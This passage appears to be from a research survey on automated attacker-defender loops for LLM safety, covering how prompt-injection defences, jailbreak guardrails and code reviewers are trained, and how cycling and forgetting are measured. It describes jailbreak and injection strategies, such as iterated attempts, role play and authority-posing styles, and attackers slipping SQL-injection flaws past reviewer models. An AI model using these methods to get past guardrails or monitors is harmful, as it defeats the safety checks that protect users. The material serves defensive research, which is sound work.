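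Liu and colleagues tested whether several aims are needed by generating criticism from a single measure, which for the defender was TPR. They write that the defender became overly aggressive, with a high TPR and a poor TNR. But in the caption to their TNR plot, they report no obvious difference between the setups, which were all around 0.9. TNR may have stayed high because the experiment removed false alarms from the criticism but left them in the selection score, which would have discarded the most aggressive rewrites. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about criticism, and the argument for including both rates in the score depends mainly on the arithmetic.

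Equal weights also fix how much false alarms count, and the operator may not agree with that weighting. Suppose 20 of 1,000 essays contain an attack. At the rates that Liu and colleagues measured on real essays, the starting prompt would catch about 2 of the 20 and flag 10 honest students. The final prompt would catch about 17 and flag 118 honest students. The defence score would rise from 0.535 to 0.86, which counts as a large improvement. That may be right if a teacher takes a second look at each flagged essay, but it is hard to justify if flagged students fail the assignment.

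Part of the increase in false alarms may come from an instruction the optimiser added. The example prompts from iterations 4 and 8 both tell the model to report an attack whenever it is in doubt. This is a mild form of rejecting everything, but it still improved the score because the gain in detection outweighed the loss from false alarms.

Benign cases must resemble the attacks, or the defender can pass the test with a shortcut. If every attack in the training set involves a payment and every benign task involves a calendar, a rule that blocks all payments gets perfect scores on both rates, but in use it would also block legitimate payments. Man and colleagues prevent this by pairing each harmful goal with a harmless one in the same environment. AEGIS scores each defence on the same essays with and without the attack, so the defence can't use the essay's topic or quality as a clue. However,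 only the attacked version has extra text around the essay, so a defence could still learn to flag any such text, including an honest note to the teacher. Adding harmless notes in the same positions would prevent this.

When the defender is an agent, it can also fail by resisting the attack and then abandoning the task. *CoDeL*, a loop that trains model weights, scores resistance and task progress separately at each step. Refusing an injection earns 2 points and obeying it loses 8. Advancing the user's task earns 1.2, standing still loses 0.15 and wasting the step loses 2.5. A defender that refuses and continues the task gets 3.2 points, while one that refuses and stands still is still rewarded, but with only 1.85. *CoDeL* also reserves a quarter of its training prompts for cases with no attack. A loop that optimises prompts could use the same scores to rank its candidates.

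### How far the AEGIS results go

Liu and colleagues tested the saved defences on 143 malicious and 100 benign essays that students had submitted to a course at National Taiwan University. The malicious essays had earned full marks without being detected. Liu's team tested the attacks separately, against a fixed, human-written defence prompt. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Measure | Iteration 0 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 4 | Iteration 6 | Iteration 8 |
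|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's TPR | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Defender's TNR | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Attacker's evasion rate | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attacker's relative score change | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The loop greatly improved detection, including of real attacks it had not trained on. The human-written prompt caught 26% of these attacks with a TNR of 0.98, and the best automated baseline, LLaMA 3.1 Guard, caught 61% with a TNR of 0.81. By iteration 2, the TPR had risen by 0.67 and nearly all of the loss in TNR had occurred. The six later iterations raised the TPR by another 0.09.

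The attacker's evasion rate is much less informative, because it starts at 97% and has almost no room to rise. The human-written defence lets through 98% of harmless essays, so text that does nothing should evade it about as often as the first attacks did. The relative score change does increase as the attacks get stronger, but it reaches its maximum at iteration 6, so this test cannot measure any progress after that.

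All the attackers are tested against one old defence, and all the defenders against one old set of attacks. No figure here comes from testing a saved attacker against a saved defender, so the results neither show cycling nor rule it out. A defender might repeatedly lose and regain its protection against the loop's own attacks without any change in its score against the students' attacks. Similar scores on the student essays could also hide changes in which essays are detected, since the TPRs of 0.78 and 0.79 at iterations 4 and 6 correspond to about 112 and 113 essays that may not be the same ones.

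Liu and colleagues also write that the TPR drops at first, when the defender faces novel attacks, and then recovers. The table shows no drop. If one occurred between the listed iterations, or against the loop's own attacks, it would be useful to know whether the defender had lost an ability it had earlier.

### RvB, a loop that restarts its attacker

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also avoid weight updates in *RvB*, but they set up the game between attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) differently. In one experiment, the blue team writes rules for a guardrail and the red team tries to get harmful answers past it. For each harmful request, the red team can revise its strategy up to three times and make up to ten attempts with each. The blue team then receives all the successful jailbreaks, looks for common patterns and adds rules to the existing set. Before the next round,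 it checks the new guardrail on three harmless prompts for every harmful one.

The defender thus learns from many attacks at once, whereas the AEGIS defender faces only the best one. It also adds rules instead of rewriting a single prompt, which makes accidental deletion less likely, although the rule set grows and new rules may interfere with old ones. The red team's agents start each round with no memory of earlier ones. This makes the attacks somewhat weaker, but it makes the rounds easier to compare, because a fall in the success rate cannot come from bad rewrites of the attacker.

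Over four rounds, the share of harmful requests that the guardrail withstood rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of attempts before a successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.1. This average excludes requests where the red team never succeeded, so it understates how much harder attacking became. False alarms stayed rare, and newer guardrails also blocked more of the attacks saved from earlier rounds. At list prices, the four rounds would have cost about $11, and the last would have cost more than four times as much as the first.

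The final guardrail blocked 99% of a sample of prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests, but the red team in the loop still got past the guardrail on 55% of its requests. The untrained guardrail had already blocked 96% of the JailbreakBench sample, so this fixed list of prompts showed little room for improvement even before training.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues had the blue team repair ten security flaws in a web application for pharmacies. They counted a repair only if the attack failed and the service still worked. This rules out patches that stop the attack by breaking the program, the software equivalent of rejecting everything. Such patches accounted for up to 60% of cases in a baseline without a red team, and for none in RvB. The comparison does not isolate the value of repeated play, because the red team's report gave the defender the faulty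 file, the relevant code and the cause of the flaw. A single good report might have prevented many of the destructive patches.

The code experiment stops after five iterations, or earlier if neither team finds anything new or the number of flaws stays the same for three iterations in a row. These rules save money, but they can stop the loop either because the program is secure or because the attacker can't find the flaws that remain.

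## Testing whether the two sides are going round in circles

A stopping rule like RvB's, which waits for changes to stop, may miss cycling because a cycling loop keeps changing. Testing whether the updates build on each other requires matches that were not part of the loop, with old attackers against new defenders and new attackers against old defenders.

### Filling and reading a cross-play table

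The operator saves both sides at the end of every round, then measures the ASR of each saved attacker against each saved defender. To make matches repeatable, the operator should also record the exact model, its settings and the judge, because a defence prompt can work much less well on another model, as the AEGIS tests showed. The operator should run old attackers with the text or skills they had when saved. If old attackers can rewrite their attacks for each defender, ten saved versions may all become much the same attacker, which would hide a cycle.

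The table below applies this to the worked example without D4. Round 1 ended with A3 and D3, round 2 with A2 and D2, and round 3 with A1 and D1. The sequence then repeats.

| | Attacker 1 (A3) | Attacker 2 (A2) | Attacker 3 (A1) | Attacker 4 (A3) | Attacker 5 (A2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 (D3) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Defender 2 (D2) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Defender 3 (D1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
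| Defender 4 (D3) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Defender 5 (D2) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, contains the results measured in the loop at the end of each round, and it stays at 0.1. Each column shows one attacker against successive defenders, so the numbers would fall from top to bottom if the defender were making lasting progress. Instead, the first column goes 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and back to 0.1. Each row shows one defender against successive attackers, and should rise from left to right if the attacker is improving. Rows 1 and 4 are identical, which means that by round 4 the defender is back where it was in round 1.

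Comparisons are safe only within a row or a column, where one opponent stays the same.

Another check is to look for triples in which each version beats the next. In Core War this is simple, because programs fight each other directly. Attack prompts do not fight attack prompts, so a prompt loop needs a substitute. One option is to treat the attacker and defender from the same round as a team, and count team i as beating team j if

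S(aᵢ, dⱼ) > S(aⱼ, dᵢ)

In the example, team 2 beats team 1 by 0.9 to 0.5, team 3 beats team 2 by the same score, and team 1 beats team 3.

A few such triples are weak evidence of cycling, because chance also produces them. If every match between teams were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, or 30 of the 120 triples among ten teams. A fairer comparison gives each attacker and each defender a single strength, chosen to fit the table as well as possible. If success depends only on the difference between the attacker's strength and the defender's, the team with the larger combined strength always wins and real cycles are impossible. The operator can then simulate many tables from these strengths, with the same number of attempts per cell, and count how many cyclic triples random error produces.

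### Fixed opponents and outside attackers

The starting attacker and defender are useful fixed opponents because any later version can be tested against them. A side that has only been circling will do better and then worse against its starting opponent. However, this check could miss circling that begins after both sides have improved substantially, because all the strategies they circle among would beat the starting opponent.

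Testing against an attacker from outside the loop avoids some of this. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes using opponents from other runs of the same experiment as a validation set. For a prompt loop, that would mean running it twice from different starting prompts and testing each run's defenders against the other run's attackers. Two runs with the same model may well share blind spots, so attacks written by people are still useful.

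Fixed opponents can also be part of the training loop. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes a poker experiment in which the evolving players also faced hand-coded strategies that never changed. This gives the players something stable to improve against, but results against those strategies are then training scores, not an independent check.

### Cliff and Miller's plots

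Researchers who evolve competing programs have drawn tables like these since 1995, when Cliff and Miller introduced CIAO plots ("current individual against ancestral opponents") for simulated pursuers and evaders. The best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and every earlier one, and each result becomes a shaded cell in a grid. Steady progress should appear as a smooth change of shade, since older opponents are easier to beat, and a regular cycle as diagonal bands. The worked example has such bands, with the same number along each diagonal.

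Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, classified 22 published CIAO plots. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles that they call tartan. None had regular bands, though some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling.

To see what such a pattern could mean, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. Each player was a set of three probabilities, one for each move. With this simple design, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and the bands appeared, though they became clear only after image processing. Irregular cycling, however, produced a tartan plot, which is also consistent with random drift, where the strategies wander without responding to each other. Cartlidge and Bullock therefore advise adding an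 analysis specific to the problem. For rock-paper-scissors, they marked the generations in which the best player on one side mostly played paper, or the best on the other mostly played rock, and looked for a repeating sequence.

In a prompt loop, someone who has not seen the scores can label each saved attack by its main idea, such as forged details or split transfers, and each defence by the threats it mentions. If attacks using forged details disappear in round 4 and return in round 9, the operator can check whether the defender dropped its warning about them in between. If it did, and the returning attack works again, that is much stronger evidence of cycling than a pattern in the grid.

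CIAO plots also cover only half of the cross-play table, because no individual plays opponents from later generations. Nolfi and Floreano filled in the other half in 1998 with a method they called a master tournament. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* explains that testing against past opponents measures progress relative to a side's own history, while adding future opponents also gives some measure of general ability.

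### What the table costs

With ten saved versions of each side, the full table has 100 cells. At 100 attempts per cell, that is 10,000 attempts, and with an agent each attempt may take many model calls. Adding an eleventh version of each side adds 21 cells, or 2,100 attempts, because the new attacker plays all eleven defenders and the new defender plays the ten older attackers. Each further round adds more attempts than the one before.

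Saving only every second version cuts the table to 25 cells, but it would hide a cycle that takes two rounds. Starting with a coarse table and filling in the cells around anything suspicious usually works better. Reducing the number of attempts per cell is probably the worst way to cut the work, although it is the most tempting.

### How noise imitates a cycle

An attacker that never changes and succeeds 45% of the time will fail all three attempts in a three-attempt window with probability 0.55³, or about 17%, and succeed in all three with probability 0.45³, or about 9%. Over six windows, there is an 83% chance that at least one contains only failures or only successes.

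Random results also rise and fall in a way that looks like a contest between the two sides. In any three consecutive, independent readings from an unchanging process, the second is the highest or the lowest two thirds of the time, ignoring ties. A series of six such readings will therefore change direction about 2.7 times on average.

The number of attempts needed to detect a real swing follows from a standard formula. With success rates p₁ and p₂ in two cells, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, the attempts needed in each cell are roughly

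n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a swing of 0.2, from 0.35 to 0.55, takes about 93 attempts per cell, and detecting a swing of 0.1 around the same level takes close to 400. These figures apply to two cells chosen in advance. An operator who searches a row of ten cells for the largest difference is making 45 comparisons, and correcting for that raises the number needed for a swing of 0.2 to about 200 attempts per cell.

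The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If 100 attempts are five tries at each of 20 tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 33 independent attempts. It would be better to use more tasks with one attempt each. Using the same tasks in every cell also helps, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out when the operator compares two cells.

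Small numbers of tasks already make some results mentioned earlier uncertain. In the training run by Man and colleagues, the guardrail's gain of 6.3 points corresponds to about four tasks. Even if no other task's outcome changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

### A prompt-only contest over 36 rounds

Pahwa and colleagues ran this kind of check on their own prompt loop. The attacker and the code reviewer were LLMs with fixed weights, and each kept a library of written skills. The two competed on Grimoire, an open-source bookmark manager, and the only flaw allowed was SQL injection, in which a user's input becomes part of a database command.

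At the start of a round, each side received its best-scoring skills in its system prompt. The score combined a skill's success rate with how often and how recently it had worked. The attacker then edited the code, and the reviewer accepted or rejected the change without seeing the attacker's plan. A separate verifier agent decided whether the change had introduced a reachable flaw. After the round, both sides proposed new skills, recorded which existing ones had helped or hurt, and permanently removed any skill that had enough results and a success rate below 25%. In some rounds the attacker had to make a harmless change, to test the reviewer for false alarms.

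The verifier confirmed a flaw in 20 of the 36 rounds, and the reviewer missed nine of them.

| | Rounds 1–6 | 7–12 | 13–18 | 19–24 | 25–30 | 31–36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws missed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Evasion rate | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Pahwa and colleagues compared the curve with what a fixed attacker would produce if it succeeded 45% of the time, and all six windows fell inside that range. In blocks of twelve rounds, the evasion rates were 0.33, 0.71 and 0.29. A fixed attacker gave a spread at least that large in 28% of simulated runs, so the pattern may reflect chance rather than the reviewer learning, the attacker adapting and the reviewer finally winning. Pahwa and colleagues do not claim that the last window shows the reviewer winning.

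The comparison isn't evidence against cycling either. With only two to four attempts in a window, a central 95% range for a fixed attacker runs from no successes to all successes, so every possible result falls inside it. The curve would look much the same whether both sides were cycling, improving or not changing.

The skill libraries provide a little more evidence. Six of the attacker's 29 proposed skills were pruned, in rounds 8 and 10, when the reviewer was catching most flaws. This could mean that the attacker was dropping tricks that had stopped working. However, Pahwa and colleagues chose that window after seeing the results, and two randomly timed events would fall in the same one of six windows one time in six. None of the reviewer's 24 skills were pruned, but a defeat counted against only the skills the reviewer had cited, whereas it counted against every skill displayed to the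 attacker. A cycle would also require the attacker to return to a dropped trick, and the pruning record contains no sign of that.

The scoring also had a weakness, because a reviewer that rejected every change would have earned 40 points, more than the 34 that the actual reviewer earned. The model happened not to settle on that policy, but the scoring did not discourage it.

### Populations and peer-relative credit

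The weight-training experiments in the same work are much larger. Pahwa and colleagues trained four attackers and four reviewers, each a separate adapter on the same frozen seven-billion-parameter model. They used several of each because a single pair tended to collapse onto one strategy, after which neither side learned much.

In each round, two attackers receive the same assignment, which specifies a place in the code, a type of flaw and four frozen reviewers. If an attacker's change builds, passes the tests and contains a flaw that a real exploit can trigger, its reward is one minus the reviewers' average confidence in the correct answer. If not, its reward is zero. Each attacker's peer-relative credit is its own reward minus the other's, so rewards of 0.32 and 0.68 give credits of −0.36 and +0.36. A hard assignment lowers both rewards, so the subtraction leaves mainly the difference in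 skill. Reviewers receive credit in the same way.

Every 50 rounds, a tournament removes the weakest member of each population, judged by its results and by how different it is from the others. A modified copy of a stronger member, or a blend of two stronger members, replaces it.

The next table gives the reviewers' balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) on the training application and four unfamiliar ones.

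| Training method | Grimoire | Unfamiliar applications |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| One attacker and one reviewer | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four separate pairs, majority vote | 83.2% | 62.2% |
| Populations, credit not matched by assignment | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| Populations, peer-relative credit | 87.0% | 64.8% |

Populations with peer-relative credit beat the single pair by 3.4 points on unfamiliar code, and 2.3 of those points disappear without matched credit. Without the tournament's removals and its preference for variety, accuracy fell to 63.6%, and collapsed runs rose from one in twelve to five in twelve. Collapse here means a trivial policy, a single strategy or unstable training, so these figures provide evidence about narrowing but little about cycling.

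The prompt-only result mentioned earlier, 60.5% on the same unfamiliar applications, comes from a run separate from the 36-round contest. In the prompt-only run, both sides periodically rewrote a text memory of lessons. The reviewer ended 1.2 points above supervised training alone, while the attacks stayed less varied than under weight training. The final score can't show whether the two sides were going round in circles or had stalled after one useful rewrite, because either could end at 60.5%.

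### Did the weight-training loop go round?

The attackers' evasion rate against the current reviewer stayed near 0.14 for all 1,000 rounds, with no significant trend. A flat rate could mean that both sides were improving, that they were cycling, or that both had stopped learning. Pahwa and colleagues therefore tested each side against frozen copies of its starting opponents. Attacker evasion rose from 0.19 to 0.37 in these tests and reviewer accuracy from 62% to 89%, which rules out the possibility that both had stopped learning.

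Pahwa and colleagues report the same figures, 0.19 and 0.37, for a separate control in which the attacker trained against a fixed reviewer, which is odd and weakens the attacker's half of this evidence. If both results are correct, training against a changing reviewer gave the attacker no extra benefit that this test could detect. The reviewer did benefit from a changing opponent, since training against a fixed attacker gave only 60.8% on unfamiliar code.

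Their cross-play table has 120 valid attacks per cell, which gives a 95% margin of error between 0.04 and 0.09. The average attack success rate was 0.05 for earlier attackers against later reviewers, 0.38 for later attackers against earlier reviewers, and 0.14 on the diagonal. This is the smooth gradation that Cliff and Miller associated with progress. Some attackers also did better against particular reviewers than overall strength would predict. That could be specialisation, though Pahwa and colleagues note that success rates close to zero can create the same effect.

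They also explain why they do not test for cycling by counting "incomparable" pairs of reviewers, in which each does better than the other against some attacker. With noisy cells, nearly every pair qualifies. Random shuffling gave about 14 of the 15 possible pairs, so the count would be high whether the reviewers were improving steadily or going in circles.

They also test whether each side responds to the other. They label the strategies in every round and measure how much one side's last move improves predictions of the other's next move, beyond what the other's own last move provides. They repeat this after shifting one sequence in time relative to the other, which breaks any real connection but keeps each sequence's internal pattern. The score was 0.24 for the real sequences and averaged 0.03 for the shifted ones. This helps with the ambiguity in tartan plots, because strategies that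 merely drift should not predict each other. A trend common to both sides could still raise the score, however.

The final reviewer caught 94.2% of the attacks that had got past earlier reviewers, which makes a large cycle unlikely. But fifteen pairs imply only six saved reviewers, and if these were spread across 1,000 rounds, a short cycle could have started and ended between two of them.

The test against an outside attacker is less informative. The reviewer scored 62.3% against attacks from a separate training run, but no other reviewer was tested on those attacks, so there is no score to compare it with.

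Pahwa and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, where attackers rewrite harmful requests and the defender is a guard model that screens them. The final attacker got past the guard saved a quarter of the way through training 38.2% of the time, the guard from the halfway point 31.5%, and the final guard 9.3%. Attackers from the same two earlier points got past the final guard 5.1% and 6.4% of the time. The attackers' success rate against WildGuard, a public guard model not used in the training, also rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. Three versions are too few to detect a cycle, but the changes all suggest that both sides improved.

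### The evidence on prompt loops

None of this applies directly to a loop that only rewrites text. The weight-training runs used populations and could draw on stored opponents, both of which should make cycling less likely. Pahwa and colleagues report no cross-play table for their single pair. Yu and colleagues also play saved versions against each other, but they too train weights on both sides.

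The reasons to expect cycles in prompt loops come mostly from theory and from related contests. For example, Kumar and colleagues counted cycles among Core War programs edited by an LLM. The AEGIS tests don't settle the question. In RvB, newer guardrails did better against old attacks, the opposite of what a cycle would produce, but only over four rounds. The loop that Man and colleagues run already includes many of the matches needed for a cross-play table, but it has too few tasks and updates to reveal anything except a large swing. These studies don't establish how often real prompt loops cycle.

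A test on the scale of the 36-round contest would be feasible. Saving both libraries every six rounds would give six attackers and six reviewers, or 36 pairings. Testing each pairing on 100 attacks would take 3,600 reviews. The original run produced 20 confirmed flaws, so the saved attackers would have to write many more. Each attacker could write 100 changes and all six reviewers could review the same 600, so most of the work would be reading the code.

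## Measuring forgetting and replaying old attacks

An operator who cannot run a full cross-play table can still check for forgetting by keeping a set of old attacks and rerunning them against the current defence. Yu and colleagues use stored attacks in DACE, a loop that trains model weights, both to measure how much the defender has forgotten and to train it to forget less.

### The forgetting statistic on four attacks

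The forgetting statistic F is the average change in success rate since an earlier time t₀, among attacks that worked at t₀. A positive F means these attacks work better now, on average, than they did then. Suppose four attacks on the rent-paying agent each succeeded on their only attempt in round 3. The operator saved the round 3 defence, so they can run each attack twenty more times against it, and then twenty times against the round 8 defence.

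| Attack | Only attempt in round 3 | Twenty new attempts, round 3 defence | Twenty attempts, round 8 defence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged details | success | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Split transfer | success | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Fake approval | success | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Calendar note | success | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |

The new attempts average 0.55 against the old defence and 0.60 against the current one, so F is 0.05. The margin of error is about 0.14, so F alone gives no evidence of forgetting. But the fake approval and the calendar note work far more often than before, and by more than chance would explain. The defence's improvement against forged details offsets these increases in the average, so it is worth reporting F alongside a list of the attacks whose success rates rose most.

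The table also shows why the baseline needs new attempts. Using the original record would set the baseline success rate at 100% and give F = 0.60 − 1 = −0.40, which looks like a large improvement. Most of the apparent gain comes from selecting attacks that had already succeeded. An attack that works 30% of the time will sometimes succeed on its only attempt and be recorded at 100%. On replay, its success rate falls towards 30% even if the defence hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

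Yu and colleagues define the ASR as a probability, so their definition has no such bias. The bias appears when an operator uses the same attempts to select an attack and to compute its baseline. Using separate attempts for selection and measurement removes it. This also guards against the opposite error, since an operator who collects attacks that an earlier defence blocked will see some of them succeed later by luck, and may mistake that for forgetting.

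Even with new attempts, F misses any protection that the defender gained after the starting point t₀ and has since lost. Yu and colleagues write down a training objective that penalises the largest F over all earlier starting points, but this can still miss lost protection. The set for each starting point contains only attacks that the attacker produced at that time and that succeeded then. If the round 5 defender had learned to stop an attack from round 2, that attack is not in the round 5 set, so the objective misses it when it works again in round 9. It is safer to keep one growing list of attacks and compare each attack's current success rate with its rate against the best earlier defence. That earlier rate also needs remeasuring, because the lowest of several noisy measurements is usually too low.

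### How a defence prompt loses a rule

An LLM that rewrites a defence prompt may drop a rule because none of the latest failures involves it. If each rewrite keeps a given rule with probability 0.95, the rule has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of surviving twenty rewrites. A length limit makes such losses more likely, since a new rule then has to replace existing text. A rule that works well is at particular risk, because it prevents the failures that would show why it is needed.

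A skill library can lose useful skills even if nobody rewrites them. In the 36-round contest that Pahwa and colleagues ran, the procedure removed any skill that had enough results and succeeded less than 25% of the time. If five results were enough, a skill that truly works 40% of the time would be removed about a third of the time, because it would have at most one success. Each side's prompt also showed only its best-scoring skills, and the score favoured recent success. A skill against invoice attacks would therefore fall in the ranking while the attacker tried something else. Once it dropped out of the prompt, it would have little chance of succeeding again.

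It is unclear how often real prompt loops lose useful rules in these ways, because a final score does not show which rules disappeared. An operator can measure the loss by running the rewriting step several times with no new failures to fix and counting the rules that remain. Not every missing rule matters, though, and in *Selm* the score on the spreadsheet benchmark improved in a pass that demoted four skills.

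Prompts are easier to repair than weights. An operator can reload an old copy of a model's weights, but this discards everything the model has learned since, and comparing the two copies will not show which changes let an old attack back in. With a prompt, the operator can test the attack against saved versions. If the attack fails against version 1 and works against version 20, and it switched from failing to working only once, a binary search finds the responsible edit after testing at most five versions. The operator can then put back the missing sentence without changing the rest of the prompt. Later rules may conflict with the restored sentence, so the operator needs to test the attack again.

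### The grid of attack types in DACE

A store of old attacks can only help against the kinds of attack it contains. DACE therefore rewards its attacker for variety as well as success. It sorts jailbreaks into a grid of 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 types of harm (such as violent crime, privacy and elections) and 10 styles (such as role play, misspelling and posing as an authority). The attacker must state which cell each of its attacks belongs to.

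The coverage reward depends on how much the new attack evens out the archive across the grid. Let H be the entropy of the archive, which is highest when every cell holds the same number of attacks. The reward is

R = max(0, (H with the new attack − H without it) / (largest increase that any cell could give))

In a small grid whose four cells hold 6, 2, 1 and 1 attacks, a new attack in either of the emptiest cells raises the entropy by 0.080, the largest possible increase, and earns a reward of 1. A new attack in the cell with two raises the entropy by 0.032 and earns 0.032/0.080 = 0.40. In the cell with six, it lowers the entropy and earns nothing. Without the division by the largest possible increase, the reward would shrink as the archive grew, because one more attack hardly changes the entropy of an archive of thousands. The attacker receives the full coverage reward if the attack succeeds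 and half if it fails.

The attacker could collect this reward by declaring a rare cell but writing a common attack. Yu and colleagues checked for this by having a separate classifier relabel 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. Its labels matched both parts of the declared label 94% to 96% of the time, with no downward trend.

### One stored attack from entry to removal

Every new successful attack enters the archive, whichever cell it belongs to. The archive also serves as the defender's replay pool, and it keeps two counts for each attack, its successes s and its failures f. The estimated success rate is

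(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

The added 1 and 2 act like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keep the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there is little evidence. A newly stored attack starts with one success. At the start of every round, the procedure multiplies both counts by 0.9, because old results come from a defender that has since changed. In each replay the defender writes four answers, and the replay counts as a success if any of them is unsafe and as a failure otherwise. The procedure deletes an attack when its estimate is below 0.45 and its two counts total more than 2.

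| Event | s | f | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds and enters the pool | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A new round begins | 0.9 | 0 | 0.66 |
| First replay, four safe answers | 0.9 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Second replay, four safe answers | 0.9 | 2 | 0.39 |

After the second replay, the counts add up to 2.9 and the estimate is below 0.45, so the attack leaves the pool. If the second replay had produced an unsafe answer, the estimate would have risen to 0.59. One appendix puts the earliest possible removal later than the second replay, which does not match the stated rule.

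Two clean replays, totalling eight safe answers, are fairly weak evidence that an attack no longer works. An attack that succeeds on 10% of answers still has a 43% chance of producing eight safe answers in a row. Discarding such an attack may not matter much in a pool of thousands, since similar attacks remain. A prompt loop with twenty stored attacks could keep them all.

DACE chooses which stored attacks to replay by Thompson sampling. For each attack, it draws a random success rate from the range the counts make plausible, then replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws. An attack with few trials has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be replayed.

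How well this balances known threats against uncertain ones depends on the size of the pool. Suppose one attack has nine successes and one failure, while almost every other attack has one success and no failures. The well-tested attack has the higher estimate, 0.83 against 0.67. In a pool of 100, it would be replayed in about 60% of steps, compared with 32% for a typical new attack. But in a full DACE pool of 4,000, only the top 0.8% of draws are selected for replay. The well-tested attack would then be replayed about a ninth as often as a new one, because its single failure makes a draw very close to 1 unlikely. An operator with a large pool could reserve some replay places for the attacks with the highest estimates.

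Each defender step in DACE combines the 32 replays with 64 new attacks, which increases the compute for a round by about 25%. In a prompt loop, replay would mean scoring every candidate defence on old attacks as well as new ones. With five candidates, 30 old attacks and four attempts each, replay would add 600 runs per defender turn. The stored attacks also cannot adapt to a new defence, unlike archived opponents that can still respond.

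### MAGIC and Self-RedTeam, two loops without replay

DACE takes the structure of its game from *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), an earlier loop that trains model weights. MAGIC first teaches an attacker model 20 ways to rewrite a harmful request, then trains the attacker and a separate defender model in alternation. Self-RedTeam instead has a single model play both roles. Wen and colleagues argue that this creates a conflict because the same weights have to serve opposite aims. Neither MAGIC nor Self-RedTeam stores old attacks for replay.

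The equilibrium that MAGIC aims for would rule out forgetting, because it requires the defender to give the best reply to every possible attack, including those the current attacker never sends. Wen and colleagues prove that such a defender always answers safely if a safe answer, such as a refusal, is available. But the training only approximates this equilibrium, and the defender is trained only on attacks its current attacker writes, so it can forget how to handle others.

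Wen and colleagues also ran saved attackers against saved defenders on 320 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The attacker improved early in training, the defender adapted quickly, and the results then stabilised. They interpreted this as the two sides reaching an equilibrium.

A later test by Yu and colleagues suggests another reason the contest may have settled. They ran the attackers from both loops against four models that neither had trained against, using 600 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

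| Attacker | Average ASR at step 150 | Average ASR at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 43.88% | 14.33% |
| DACE | 63.46% | 67.71% |

An untrained attacker achieved 33.46%, so by step 300 the MAGIC attacker was worse than one with no training. The four target models did not change, so the fall came from the attacker losing much of its ability. A contest can look settled either because the defender has become strong or because the attacker has become weak. These figures come from single training runs.

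Yu and colleagues present forgetting as a common fault of attack-defence loops, but they do not replay old attacks against the defenders from MAGIC or Self-RedTeam, so for those two baselines they assert forgetting without testing it. Their measurements come from running DACE with and without its replay pool.

### What changed without the replay pool

For each version of DACE, Yu and colleagues replayed 4,000 attacks archived around steps 100, 200 and 300 against that version's final defender. The last column gives the ASR on WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts.

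| Version | Attacks from step 100 | From step 200 | From step 300 | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| No replay pool | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| No coverage reward | 9.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 15.0% |

Older attacks work best against the final defender when the pool is removed, which is what forgetting would produce, but an attack's age makes almost no difference when the pool is used. Removing the coverage reward makes old attacks only slightly more effective than in the full system, so the protection seems to come mainly from replay.

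Calculating the forgetting statistic, F, from these numbers would require subtracting the earlier success rates. If we assume that each attack was certain to succeed when it entered the archive, F for step 100 is −0.76 without the pool and −0.93 with it, which would mean that neither defender forgot anything. The right baseline is the rate at which the same attacks succeed in new attempts against the step 100 defender, but the results do not include it. Some of the 24.5% may come from attacks that the defender never learned to stop.

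The comparison also favours the full system, because its defender may have retrained on some of the test attacks. A low rate on those attacks could mean that the defender remembers particular texts rather than that it has kept a general skill. Keeping half of the stored attacks out of replay, and measuring forgetting only on that half, would distinguish the two. Each version was also tested on attacks from its own archive, and each result comes from one training run.

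WildJailbreak is a better guide to general protection. Without the pool, the ASR rises from 6.8% to 16.0%, far more than the variation between three full runs (6.2% to 7.6%). But adding the pool to a MAGIC-style loop without the grid only reduced the rate from 19.8% to 17.8%. Three runs of MAGIC itself ranged from 18.1% to 21.2%, so that gain could be noise. Replay seems to help much more when the stored attacks are varied.

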